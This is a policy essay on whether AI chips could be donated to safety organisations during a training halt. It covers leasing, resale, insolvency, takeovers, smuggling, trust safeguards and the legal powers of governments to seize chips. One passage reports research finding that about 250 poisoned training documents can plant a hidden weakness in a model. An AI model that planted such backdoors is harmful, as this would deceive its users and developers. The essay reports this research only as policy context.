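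According to the same paper, safety research competes for chips with capability research and customers. A halt on training would remove the competition from capability research, but a company that still sold access to its models would have as much reason as before to use chips to serve customers.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety research sometimes makes AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes. It also made chatbots much more useful, which is why companies adopted it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that inspectors can measure how much computing a project uses, but find it harder to tell whether its purpose is safety or capability.

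Some safety work carries less of this risk. A test that reveals whether a model deceives its users does little to help anyone build a stronger model, while a better way to make models follow complicated instructions helps both safety and sales. Results also spread quickly. The University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used the artificial training documents from the study by Tice and colleagues in its own experiments. Safety researchers want companies to adopt their work, but companies could adopt a discovery that improved capabilities just as easily. During a halt, such discoveries would add to the overhang of better algorithms.

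The recipient could also become a frontier developer. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about four months. Normally it would still be a small competitor, since Google DeepMind had somewhere between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. But if a halt exempted safety research and stopped everyone else from training, the recipient might have the largest training cluster in use anywhere. A safety mission alone would be poor protection against this, because OpenAI also began as a non-profit meant to make AI safe.

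Forethought's worry about a hardware overhang applies less to a transfer than to Plan A. Plan A would expand the world's computing power about a hundredfold by 2033, and if the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve themselves about 25 times faster than without the expansion. Transferring existing chips would not add to the world's computing power. But if the halt failed, someone could still use the chips that a safety organisation held, which is a reason to destroy them instead.

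### Limits that would still allow research

Inspectors do not have to decide what counts as safety research if they limit the size of training runs instead. The models that Tice and colleagues trained would fit within such limits. The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP and bans them at 10^24. A 6.9-billion-parameter model would reach the first threshold after about 240 billion tokens and the second after about 24 trillion. The narrow links between groups of 128 chips would not hinder this training either, since one group could train such a model on 500 billion tokens in two days.

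A size limit would rule out some valuable experiments. Large models may fail in ways that small ones do not, and researchers who could train only small ones might miss these failures. They could still study existing large models, but could not repeat the original training with different data to find out what caused a problem. An exception for bigger experiments would need inspectors on site and approval from more than one government, because these experiments would most resemble frontier development.

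Researchers also don't need to own chips. Both of Bristol's AI safety projects used time on a shared machine. In the second, the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a model, almost regardless of the model's size. They needed models of several sizes to discover this, but not a permanent cluster.

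With remote access, the host can limit each project's chip time and check what it runs. A 10^26 FLOP run needs 28 million chip-hours. The largest allocation among the ten projects that Bristol describes is 1 million chip-hours, less than 4% of that. If that were the limit, more than 25 projects would have to pool their time for such a run, and the host would see them running parts of the same job. When a project ended, the host could give its chips to another.

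Remote access would also serve more people. An American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, has supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* Few of them could have run a large cluster themselves. There is clear demand in Britain too, where every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could meet.

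Allocation leaves the host in full control of the machine, so the host has to be at a monitored site, and someone else should be able to switch the machine off. The limits also restrain AI agents less, because agents can look for better training methods without a large run. Someone therefore has to read what the agents produce to know whether they are working on safety. A host could reduce this risk by keeping agent projects small and having outside reviewers approve the research questions and check the results before release.

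### Should a frontier company close?

In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Michael Dickens (June 2026) proposed that one leading developer close voluntarily and announce that it did not know how to make its technology safe. He argued that governments could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for this reason, and that rivals would see that cooperation might be possible. This was his reply to companies' frequent claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing because others would continue. He conceded that a shutdown would probably not lead directly to good regulation, but considered it better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

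Dickens also suggested that the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. It would not need to train new frontier models, since researchers can study existing ones, arrange access to other companies' latest models, or work on questions that don't require them.

Readers raised several objections in the discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down*:

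- Customers would move to a competitor that might care less about safety.
- A less scrupulous rival could use the closure to advertise how powerful AI had become and attract more investment.
- Shareholders could object, and employees might leave for other companies with what they knew.
- The US government might demand the company's models, research and GPUs on grounds of national security. Another reader put the odds of this at about even.

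One reader pointed out that OpenAI's board had already tried something similar and failed. The comparison is loose, because in November 2023 the board publicly dismissed Sam Altman rather than closing the company. But Altman returned after the staff rebelled, so a board cannot count on carrying out a decision that its employees and investors oppose. Nobody in the discussion could name a company that had closed because its own product was dangerous. The nearest example was closer to a transfer than a shutdown. In 2022 the owners of the clothing maker Patagonia transferred 98% of its stock, all of it non-voting, to a non-profit to pay for climate work.

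A milder proposal in the same discussion was that a company could stop developing stronger models but still sell the ones it has. It would keep some income and could move its researchers to safety work. Fist and colleagues, who favour shifts of this kind, want government policy to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that stopped alone would not have that protection. Its models would soon fall behind, its income would shrink, and it might have to give up chips just when its safety researchers needed them.

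Dickens saw a minimal chance that any company would close under current circumstances, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted only temporary delays.

Much of the effect on risk depends on what happens to the chips, though the signal Dickens wants to send does not. If the company simply closed, creditors would probably sell its hardware to the highest bidder, most likely another developer. Frontier companies also rent many of their chips from cloud providers, so a company that closes can give away only the chips it owns, and the providers can rent the rest to a competitor the next day. A company that wanted to devote all its computing to safety would have to keep paying for the rented chips or persuade the providers to take part.

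## How could transferred chips return to frontier developers?

Donated chips are still as useful to a frontier developer as they were before, and the developer can usually pay more for them than a safety organisation can. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a recipient that rented out 100,000 H100s would earn about $2.2 billion a year, five times what they cost to run. An honest manager might rent out a fifth of them just to cover the running costs of all 100,000, but those 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days.

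Transferred chips can return to frontier developers without a government order. The recipient can rent out or sell its chips, a lender can claim them, another company can acquire the recipient, and criminals can divert them.

### Leasing

In May 2026, one of the world's largest AI clusters passed from one frontier developer to another without any chips being moved. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built the cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and used it for its Grok models. SpaceX, which had since acquired xAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of it. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the cluster as having more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, including H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. That many H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just over five days.

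The companies announced the deal on 6 May. That day, Anthropic raised several usage limits for its customers and expected to have the whole cluster "within the month", according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Restarting 100,000 chips from a warehouse would take weeks, but under a lease the new user needs little more than software and a network connection.

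Both sides had strong reasons to agree. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold yearly growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold in early 2026. xAI could carry on with a second cluster, Colossus 2. SpaceX had also run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that the mixture of chips made the cluster a poor fit for training Grok but did not prevent Anthropic from using it for inference. The cluster was therefore worth over a billion dollars a month to Anthropic, even though its rival xAI could not use it well.

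Anthropic said the extra capacity would serve Claude subscribers. A safety organisation might accept a lease on those terms, since its chips would only run finished models. But each chip rented for inference can free one of the developer's own chips for training, so limiting rented chips to inference does little to slow a developer that is still allowed to train.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX soon grew to cover about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites by June, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). By October, the payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December and were capped at $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026). A recipient that rented a few spare chips to a developer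 could likewise depend on the income a few years later.

Outsiders may struggle to see this dependence. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* notes that the customer was identified as Anthropic only through a Bloomberg report, which cited a person familiar with the matter. A donor should worry if a recipient earns much of its income from one customer, won't name its users, or draws more power than its research projects need.

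### Resale

A recipient can also sell its chips, perhaps to buy newer ones. The donor may know and trust the first buyer but has no contract with the second. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some of these companies leased or sold the chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

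Early signs of chips returning to frontier developers might include a recipient describing its chips as outdated, proposing to sell them to pay for an upgrade, or moving some to an affiliated company. Each of these can be reasonable, so the donor would need to check who ends up with the chips.

### Insolvency

If a recipient can't pay its bills, it may borrow against the chips and lose them to the lender. xAI took this risk in June 2025 with a $5 billion debt facility. If it defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus and rent it to other AI companies until they are repaid, according to McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026).

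Repair costs could push a recipient towards default. McNulty puts GPU failures at about 9% a year, a figure originally from Meta's report on its Llama 3 model. That is 20 times the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre. If every failure required a new $30,000 chip, the owner of 100,000 chips would spend $270 million a year on replacements, compared with $14 million at the centre's rate. The true cost is probably lower than $270 million because technicians can fix some failures without a new chip.

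Chips are also poor security for a loan. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). Feeley argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans, and expects financially strong companies that own power supplies to buy failed firms' assets at a discount. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors are worried about how much debt young AI cloud companies have taken on.

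A bankruptcy court mainly tries to get creditors their money, so it has little reason to ask what a buyer will do with the equipment. In August 2026, a New Jersey judge cleared the bankrupt cryptocurrency miner Poolin to pursue a sale of its assets. The timetable gave the lead bidder time to buy the land next door for an AI data centre, according to Zigterman (2026), in *Poolin Cleared To Pursue Asset Sale Amid Trustee Fight*. The case is only partly comparable because Poolin was a mining business. For a safety organisation, the signs of financial trouble would be loans secured on the chips, late electricity payments and a budget that relies on high rental prices.

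### Takeover

A buyer that wants the chips can acquire the organisation that owns them. The closest real test of donated chips is Voltage Park, a cloud company that a charitable fund set up to widen access to AI computing. Sacra's *Voltage Park* reports that the Navigation Fund, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, gave the company $500 million in October 2023. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026) puts the grant at $900 million.

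In January 2026, 27 months after the first grant, Voltage Park merged with Lightning AI, a commercial cloud company. The merged business was valued at more than $2.5 billion, and the fund kept a significant stake. Voltage Park says the combined company owns more than 36,000 GPUs, which customers can use for training and other work. Even if all of them were H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 33 days. Voltage Park rented out its chips from the start and never promised to keep them for safety research, but the merger shows how easily charitable money spent on chips can become a stake in a commercial business.

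A company can sometimes get most of what it wants from another without buying it. In 2023 the start-up Inflection AI announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s and a $1.3 billion funding round in which Microsoft was a lead investor, according to insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023). In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, including two of its founders, but did not buy the company. It agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

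A safety organisation could lose its engineers in the same way and be left with chips that nobody there can run. The engineers' new employer would then be the obvious company to rent the chips. If several senior people leave at once, or the organisation signs a large licensing deal with an investor, that should prompt a check on the chips.

### How well did OpenAI's mission hold?

A recipient can also keep its name, staff and chips but change its purpose. OpenAI, the best-known case, began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money it needed for research. The non-profit's board kept control of the subsidiary, including the power to dismiss its chief executive.

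The board used that power against Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It named an interim chief executive the same day, and it also approached Anthropic about a merger. A company about to close needs neither, so these actions show that the board wanted new leadership. A reader in the discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down* was therefore wrong to believe that the board was trying to close the company.

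OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Most of those directors then left the board. A safety organisation's board could be forced to back down in the same way if it tried to stop a profitable use of its chips that the staff supported.

The later restructuring protected the mission better, with outside help. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. In return, it gave up the old limits on investors' profits,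 under which any excess would have gone to the non-profit.

So commercial pressure weakened the mission without ending it, and part of it survived because public officials could intervene. A donor should make sure someone outside the recipient has the legal power to enforce the purpose of the gift. The warning signs are a new commercial subsidiary, a rewritten charter, and directors or staff who would profit from a different use of the chips.

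### Smuggling and theft

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. An earlier study, summarised in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024.

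Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit, so they are weaker evidence of smuggling than a guilty plea.

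Prosecutors have obtained several guilty pleas in chip-smuggling cases. A Houston company and its owner admitted smuggling and unlawful exports in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants in the New York case involving replica servers pleaded guilty in October 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the scheme sent at least $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks in spring 2025.

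In another indictment, prosecutors accuse a Californian businessman, Greg Lui, of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 81 days. Taiwan also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of the newer B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

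These cases mostly involve false customers and false paperwork. Insiders could divert donated chips in similar ways, by reporting them as broken or sending them to a partner that exists only on paper. Donating chips for research would not rule out diversion either, since C4ADS (2026) lists direct purchases by universities and research institutions among the ways restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. *The Closing Window* warns that once smugglers have the chips, the lack of formal records may hide them from the financial and supply-chain checks that would otherwise locate them.

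A recipient that delays inspections, reports unusually many failures or can't produce randomly chosen chips may be losing them. Hackers could also steal computing time and leave the chips in place, as they already do when they hijack cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. A physical count wouldn't detect this, so someone has to compare the operator's job records with the machine's power use.

### Contractual and trust safeguards

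A donor could give the chips to a trustee, who would own them and lend them to the safety organisation. If the organisation went bankrupt, its creditors generally couldn't claim the chips, and a company that took it over would not acquire them. But this arrangement would not by itself stop a frontier developer from leasing the chips. Anthropic, for example, has the use of Colossus 1, which SpaceX still owns. The trustee would also need its own money, or it would depend on fees from the organisation it supervises.

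Limits on how the chips are used address leasing more directly. The trust deed could list approved users and cap the chip-hours for each project. Wording such as "for safety research" would be too loose, because a frontier developer could rent the chips to test its own next model and claim it qualified. Even precise limits need an outsider who reads the records and can cut off a project.

A ban on resale stops an honest recipient from selling chips to pay its bills. It would not have stopped Microsoft from hiring Inflection's staff, or stop a merger like Voltage Park's unless it also covered changes of control. A good ban would also cover leases and loans secured on the chips. Smugglers would ignore it. A court could award damages but probably could not recover chips from a country that refused to cooperate.

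The donor might also want a right to take the chips back if the recipient breaks the terms. Musk kept something like this in the Colossus deal, saying that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing became scarce (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). Under the terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either side could leave on 90 days' notice. That is far too slow for a safeguard, since 220,000 H100s could complete about 17 runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the two companies also postponed the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. Parties that both profit from a deal can always agree to weaken its exit clause, so a third party should have to consent to any change.

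If the donor is a frontier developer, letting it recover the chips would return them to the kind of company that was supposed to give them up. The right to recover them should instead belong to a trustee who must pass them to another safety organisation or destroy them.

Major decisions could require approval from several parties, such as the trustee, a government institute and a safety group that receives no money from the recipient. Then no single captured or bankrupt party could release the chips. But the approvers might all depend on the same donors, or might all come to believe that a sale was justified. They can also block each other when a quick decision is needed, so it makes sense to require everyone's consent to release the chips but let any one party order them switched off.

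The last safeguard is to destroy the chips when a defined event occurs, such as an unapproved transfer or a missed inspection. This should discourage takeovers, because the buyer would not get the chips. The trigger has to be something an outsider can observe, because people will argue over a phrase like "serious breach of mission" while the chips keep running. Someone must also be willing to destroy $3 billion of hardware over what might be a clerical error, and a recipient could ask a court to delay the order. At the shredding speed assumed earlier, one machine would take about 12 days to destroy 100,000 chips, which is as long as those chips would need for a 10^26 FLOP run. The custodian would therefore have to cut the power first, or use off-switches in the hardware if they existed.

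### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose a recipient has a 5% chance each year of losing control of its chips. This number is an assumption, since nobody has collected data on organisations that hold chips for safety. If the chance is the same every year, the recipient has a 95% chance of getting through one year and a 0.95^10, or 60%, chance of getting through ten. The chance of a loss within ten years is therefore 40%. The general formula is

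1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

| Assumed yearly chance of loss | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Several small risks can add up to 5% a year. If leasing, resale, insolvency, takeover, mission change and theft each had an independent 0.85% chance per year, the combined chance would be about 5% a year. The histories of OpenAI, Voltage Park and Inflection suggest that large changes can come within a few years, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because these cases are well known for having changed. The risk would probably also vary over time, for instance when a grant ran out or a new government took office.

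Safeguards that stopped half of all losses would reduce the yearly chance of loss from the assumed 5% to 2.5%, and the ten-year chance to 22%. Keeping the ten-year chance below 5% would require a yearly chance of about 0.5%, a tenth of the assumed rate. Trust deeds and contracts alone seem unlikely to achieve that for an asset that could earn billions of dollars a year.

Dividing the chips among several recipients changes the size of a loss more than its likelihood. If ten organisations each held 10,000 chips and each had a 5% yearly risk of losing control of them, at least one would almost certainly do so within ten years. If their failures were independent, the chance of all ten losing their chips would be only about 1 in 9,000, compared with a 40% chance that a single recipient with the same yearly risk would lose all 100,000. However, a fall in funding for safety research could make several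 fail in the same year. Even with independent failures, an average of four of the ten would lose their chips, and anyone who gathered those 40,000 H100s into one cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days.

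## Could a government take the chips, and for what purpose?

A trust deed or a ban on resale binds private parties, but a government can override both. It might seize chips to stop dangerous work, then store or destroy them. It might also seize them for its own AI programme, which moves the danger to a new owner. If the chips are in another country, where its courts have no authority, it could only take them by force or attack them.

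A government could use much the same domestic laws to take chips for a halt in AI development or for its own AI project. If it had collected a million H100s to enforce a halt and then changed its mind, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 1.2 days. A rival government could not tell a storage programme from a secret AI project unless its own inspectors had access.

### American powers over chips

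| Power | What it allows | Payment to the owner | Untested for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent domain | Taking ownership for a public purpose, if Congress has authorised it | Market value | Whether the government could avoid paying by calling the chips dangerous |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first and directing how companies use materials and facilities | The normal price for whatever the government buys | Whether a president could order whole data centres to switch off |
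| Emergency economic powers | Freezing property in which foreigners have an interest | Usually none | Whether a few foreign investors in an American company would be enough |
| Forfeiture | Taking property involved in a crime, normally through a court | None | How it would apply to illegal training, which is not yet a crime |

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court reads "public use" broadly, and in a 2015 case about raisins it confirmed that the duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) applies the rule to Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies. It argues that taking half is still a taking, even if it is called a one-time tax.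 By that reasoning, a government that took only a company's surplus chips would still owe the company their value.

A training ban that left the chips with their owners would probably cost the government much less, because courts often deny compensation when a rule only lowers the value of property. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for chips it ordered destroyed. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened nearby apple orchards without paying for them. Federal courts also rejected claims for compensation after the government ordered owners to destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. Government lawyers could argue that AI chips are a comparable danger. The owners would reply that a chip harms nobody by existing and that the government lets identical chips serve customers. Since nobody can predict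 who would win, a government planning to destroy chips on a large scale should budget for compensation.

A president also needs authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition private property (Schadlow, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*), but Congress let that power lapse after the war (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

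The act's remaining powers are broad. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government routinely uses the act to move its orders to the front of the queue. A second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War and has barely used it since. Federal rules for allocation orders allow directives that prohibit the use of selected items, which seems to let the government order chips switched off. But if China were still training AI models, AI companies could argue that such an order weakened national defence.

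Rozenshtein thinks a demand under the Defense Production Act gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. The government could therefore probably demand computing time from a cloud company, but an order to hand over the hardware permanently would look much like requisition, a power that Congress let lapse. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests keeping the allocation power for emergencies.

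The act also has to be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 and that a bill before Congress would extend them by five years. The powers had already lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was still planning to spend money on oil refining under the act.

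Emergency economic powers apply to fewer chips. Under a 1977 law, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Blocking freezes the property without changing its owner, and the law allows confiscation only in narrow circumstances connected with hostilities or attacks. A president could use this power to freeze a Chinese-owned cluster in Virginia, but the law is poorly suited to chips owned by an American company.

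Forfeiture costs the government least, since courts use it to take property involved in a crime. In the Houston smuggling case, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The government could not use forfeiture to take lawfully owned surplus chips unless Congress first made it a crime to train with them. American agencies often auction forfeited property, so frontier developers could buy the chips back unless Congress banned these auctions for AI chips.

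### Taking chips for a state programme

In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute was about a model's terms of use, but the government could put similar pressure on a chip owner. Refusing an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. He adds that the threat alone may change a company's behaviour.

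The Defense Production Act could serve very different plans for AI. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, proposes using it to build a public cloud computing service. A US congressional commission has suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticise that idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe a project that would use the act to channel chips into a desert compound, which satellites could easily see and China would have reason to attack.

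A government may not need to seize chips if it controls the companies that own them. The US government now holds equity stakes in 40 companies. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) calls these stakes bids for control. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, though he did not think this was very likely on the current path.

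A government that seized AI chips could start its own AI programme with far more computing power than a safety organisation would ever receive. The five largest American owners held about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With a tenth of these, a government could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a day, and a run roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's in under two weeks. Taking chips from private companies therefore reduces risk only if the halt also applies to the government that takes them.

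### China's legal position

China's constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. The Civil Code requires the state to return property it requisitions in an emergency and to pay for any damage or loss. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation, and owners must comply.

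On paper this resembles American law, but a Chinese company is much less likely to persuade a court to block something the Communist Party's leaders want. State-owned telecoms companies also run some of the country's largest data centres, so the government could often order their managers to hand over the chips. How much it would pay private owners for AI chips is untested, as it is in the United States.

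### What would it cost to buy them all?

The table shows three ways of pricing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the estimated 40 million sold by September 2026. The resale row assumes that chips have lost 57% of their value, the same percentage by which H100 rental prices fell.

| Basis | 20 million chips | 40 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| New, at $30,000 each | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion |
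| Resale, after a 57% fall | $260 billion | $520 billion |
| One year's rent at $2.50 per hour | $440 billion | $880 billion |

A government that takes property temporarily generally owes the owner the rent it could have earned. At these prices, about 16 months of rent would cost as much as buying the chips new, and seven months as much as buying them at resale value. For a pause of several years, a government should therefore buy the chips even if it only wants to store them. Rental prices would collapse once nobody could train, but owners would claim the price from before the ban. American courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the same government project that takes the property, and owners would argue that the ban and the purchase were one project.

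No single government would have to pay for all the world's chips. The 11 million H100-equivalents owned by the five American companies would cost about $340 billion new, or roughly $150 billion at the resale rate, though some are in other countries. Taking the buildings and networks too would add perhaps $22,000 per chip, judging by the cost of Isambard-AI, so there is a strong financial case for taking only the processors.

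### Lenders and buyouts

Many chips are collateral for loans, so a government that took them would have to deal with lenders as well as owners. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation to suppliers whose claims on unfinished Navy boats became worthless when the government took the boats. A lender with a claim on chips would probably have a similar right to payment, which would normally come out of the owner's compensation.

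That compensation may not cover the debt. If a company had borrowed $20,000 against each chip and received the resale value of $12,900, it would still owe $7,100 per chip, or $7.1 billion on a million chips. A cloud company that had lost its source of income could hardly repay this, so the lender would bear much of the loss. A voluntary buyout at a higher price would cost the government more, but it could lead lenders to support the halt instead of opposing it.

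Krueger, who wants to dismantle the whole supply chain, suggests buying out the companies and buying back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large mark-up. Buying 100,000 of these chips at $60,000 each, double the new price, would cost $6 billion, only 1% of the $600 billion bill. But if owners expected the offer, they could keep chips off the register and wait, while manufacturers kept making more to sell to the government. Smuggling would also become more profitable.

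The government could remove much of this incentive by paying only for chips made before it announced the scheme, and could check serial numbers and signatures against the manufacturer's records. The Defense Production Act already forbids hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce, which might help if a president designated AI chips as scarce.

The buyback price should also fall over time. An owner who can still rent out an H100 at $2.50 per hour earns about $1,800 a month, or about $1,450 after running costs. If the government starts by offering $30,000, its offer has to fall by about 5% a month to make waiting unprofitable. No plausible price would persuade someone who is hiding chips to train a forbidden model, so a buyback would have to come with criminal penalties and rewards for people who report hidden clusters.

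### If a company stops, who gets its chips?

In the discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one reader expected the US government to demand a closing company's models, research and GPUs. If it did, the shutdown would only transfer them to the government programme or competitor with the best political connections.

The reader who put the odds of this at about even argued that most of the government did not take human-level AI seriously, and doubted that the government could build an organisation as good at developing AI as the leading companies. One reply was that officials could want a militarily useful technology without believing in human-level AI, and that they could pass it to an existing contractor such as OpenAI. Hegseth's threat in February supports this, since he was willing to use emergency law over the terms of a single model.

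The strongest answer to the forced-transfer argument is that a government can take a company's hardware, but American law doesn't let it force the company's researchers to work for the new owner. According to a comment in the same discussion, most of the value of a shutdown would come from those researchers no longer making AI more capable. The model weights can partly replace the researchers, because today's models can do some of the research, so this answer gets weaker as models improve.

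If two companies each had a million H100s and the government gave the first company's chips, and nothing else, to the second, the second could train twice as fast. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would go 41% faster. It could get much of this gain without a seizure by renting the cloud chips the first company gave up. A company that wants to stop safely therefore has to worry about its contracts and weights at least as much as confiscation.

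### Would destroying the chips first prevent this?

A company could try to destroy its chips before the government took them, but it could do this only with chips it owns, and the work would be slow. For 100,000 H100s, 100 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 16 days just to take the modules out of the servers, at the one hour per server assumed earlier. Such a large operation would be hard to keep secret, and a court can issue a temporary order to stop it within days.

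Destroying the chips would also leave the weights intact. The company could delete its own copies in minutes, but customers, cloud partners or former employees might have others. Chips are easier to replace than weights, so a government that recovered a copy could run it on other hardware even if the original chips had been shredded.

The legal exposure would depend heavily on timing:

- Before any government order, the main danger would come from lenders and shareholders. A loan agreement normally forbids a borrower to destroy the security, and shareholders could ask why the directors had scrapped $3 billion of equipment that the company could have sold. Dickens believes that Anthropic could lawfully shut itself down because it is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit. Even if he is right, closing a business is easier to defend in court than destroying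 its assets.
- After an order under the Defense Production Act, destroying the chips could be a crime.
- If the chips served military customers, prosecutors might try to use the federal sabotage law, which covers destroying national defence material with intent to obstruct the national defence. The directors would say that they meant to prevent a catastrophe, and no court appears to have considered such a defence for AI chips.

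A company that wants the option of destroying its chips should therefore prepare long before a crisis. It could write that power into its charter and loan agreements, own the chips instead of renting them, and arrange for independent witnesses. One reader in the same discussion advised companies about to go public to secure the option of shutting down first. These steps would reduce the risk from private lawsuits, but they would not bind a government that wanted the chips.

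### Seizing or striking chips abroad

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an Executive Council order to give up its own AI hardware after a violation, but the draft's provision for force has no such veto. If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member could take "protective actions" on its own, and the council would review them afterwards.

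The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the intended sequence as sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware. Scher and colleagues would also require a member to keep its action necessary and proportionate, publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and not annex territory. It would have to stop once the dangerous work had ended, or once inspectors had verified that the clusters had been surrendered or destroyed. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a lawful strike as aggression.

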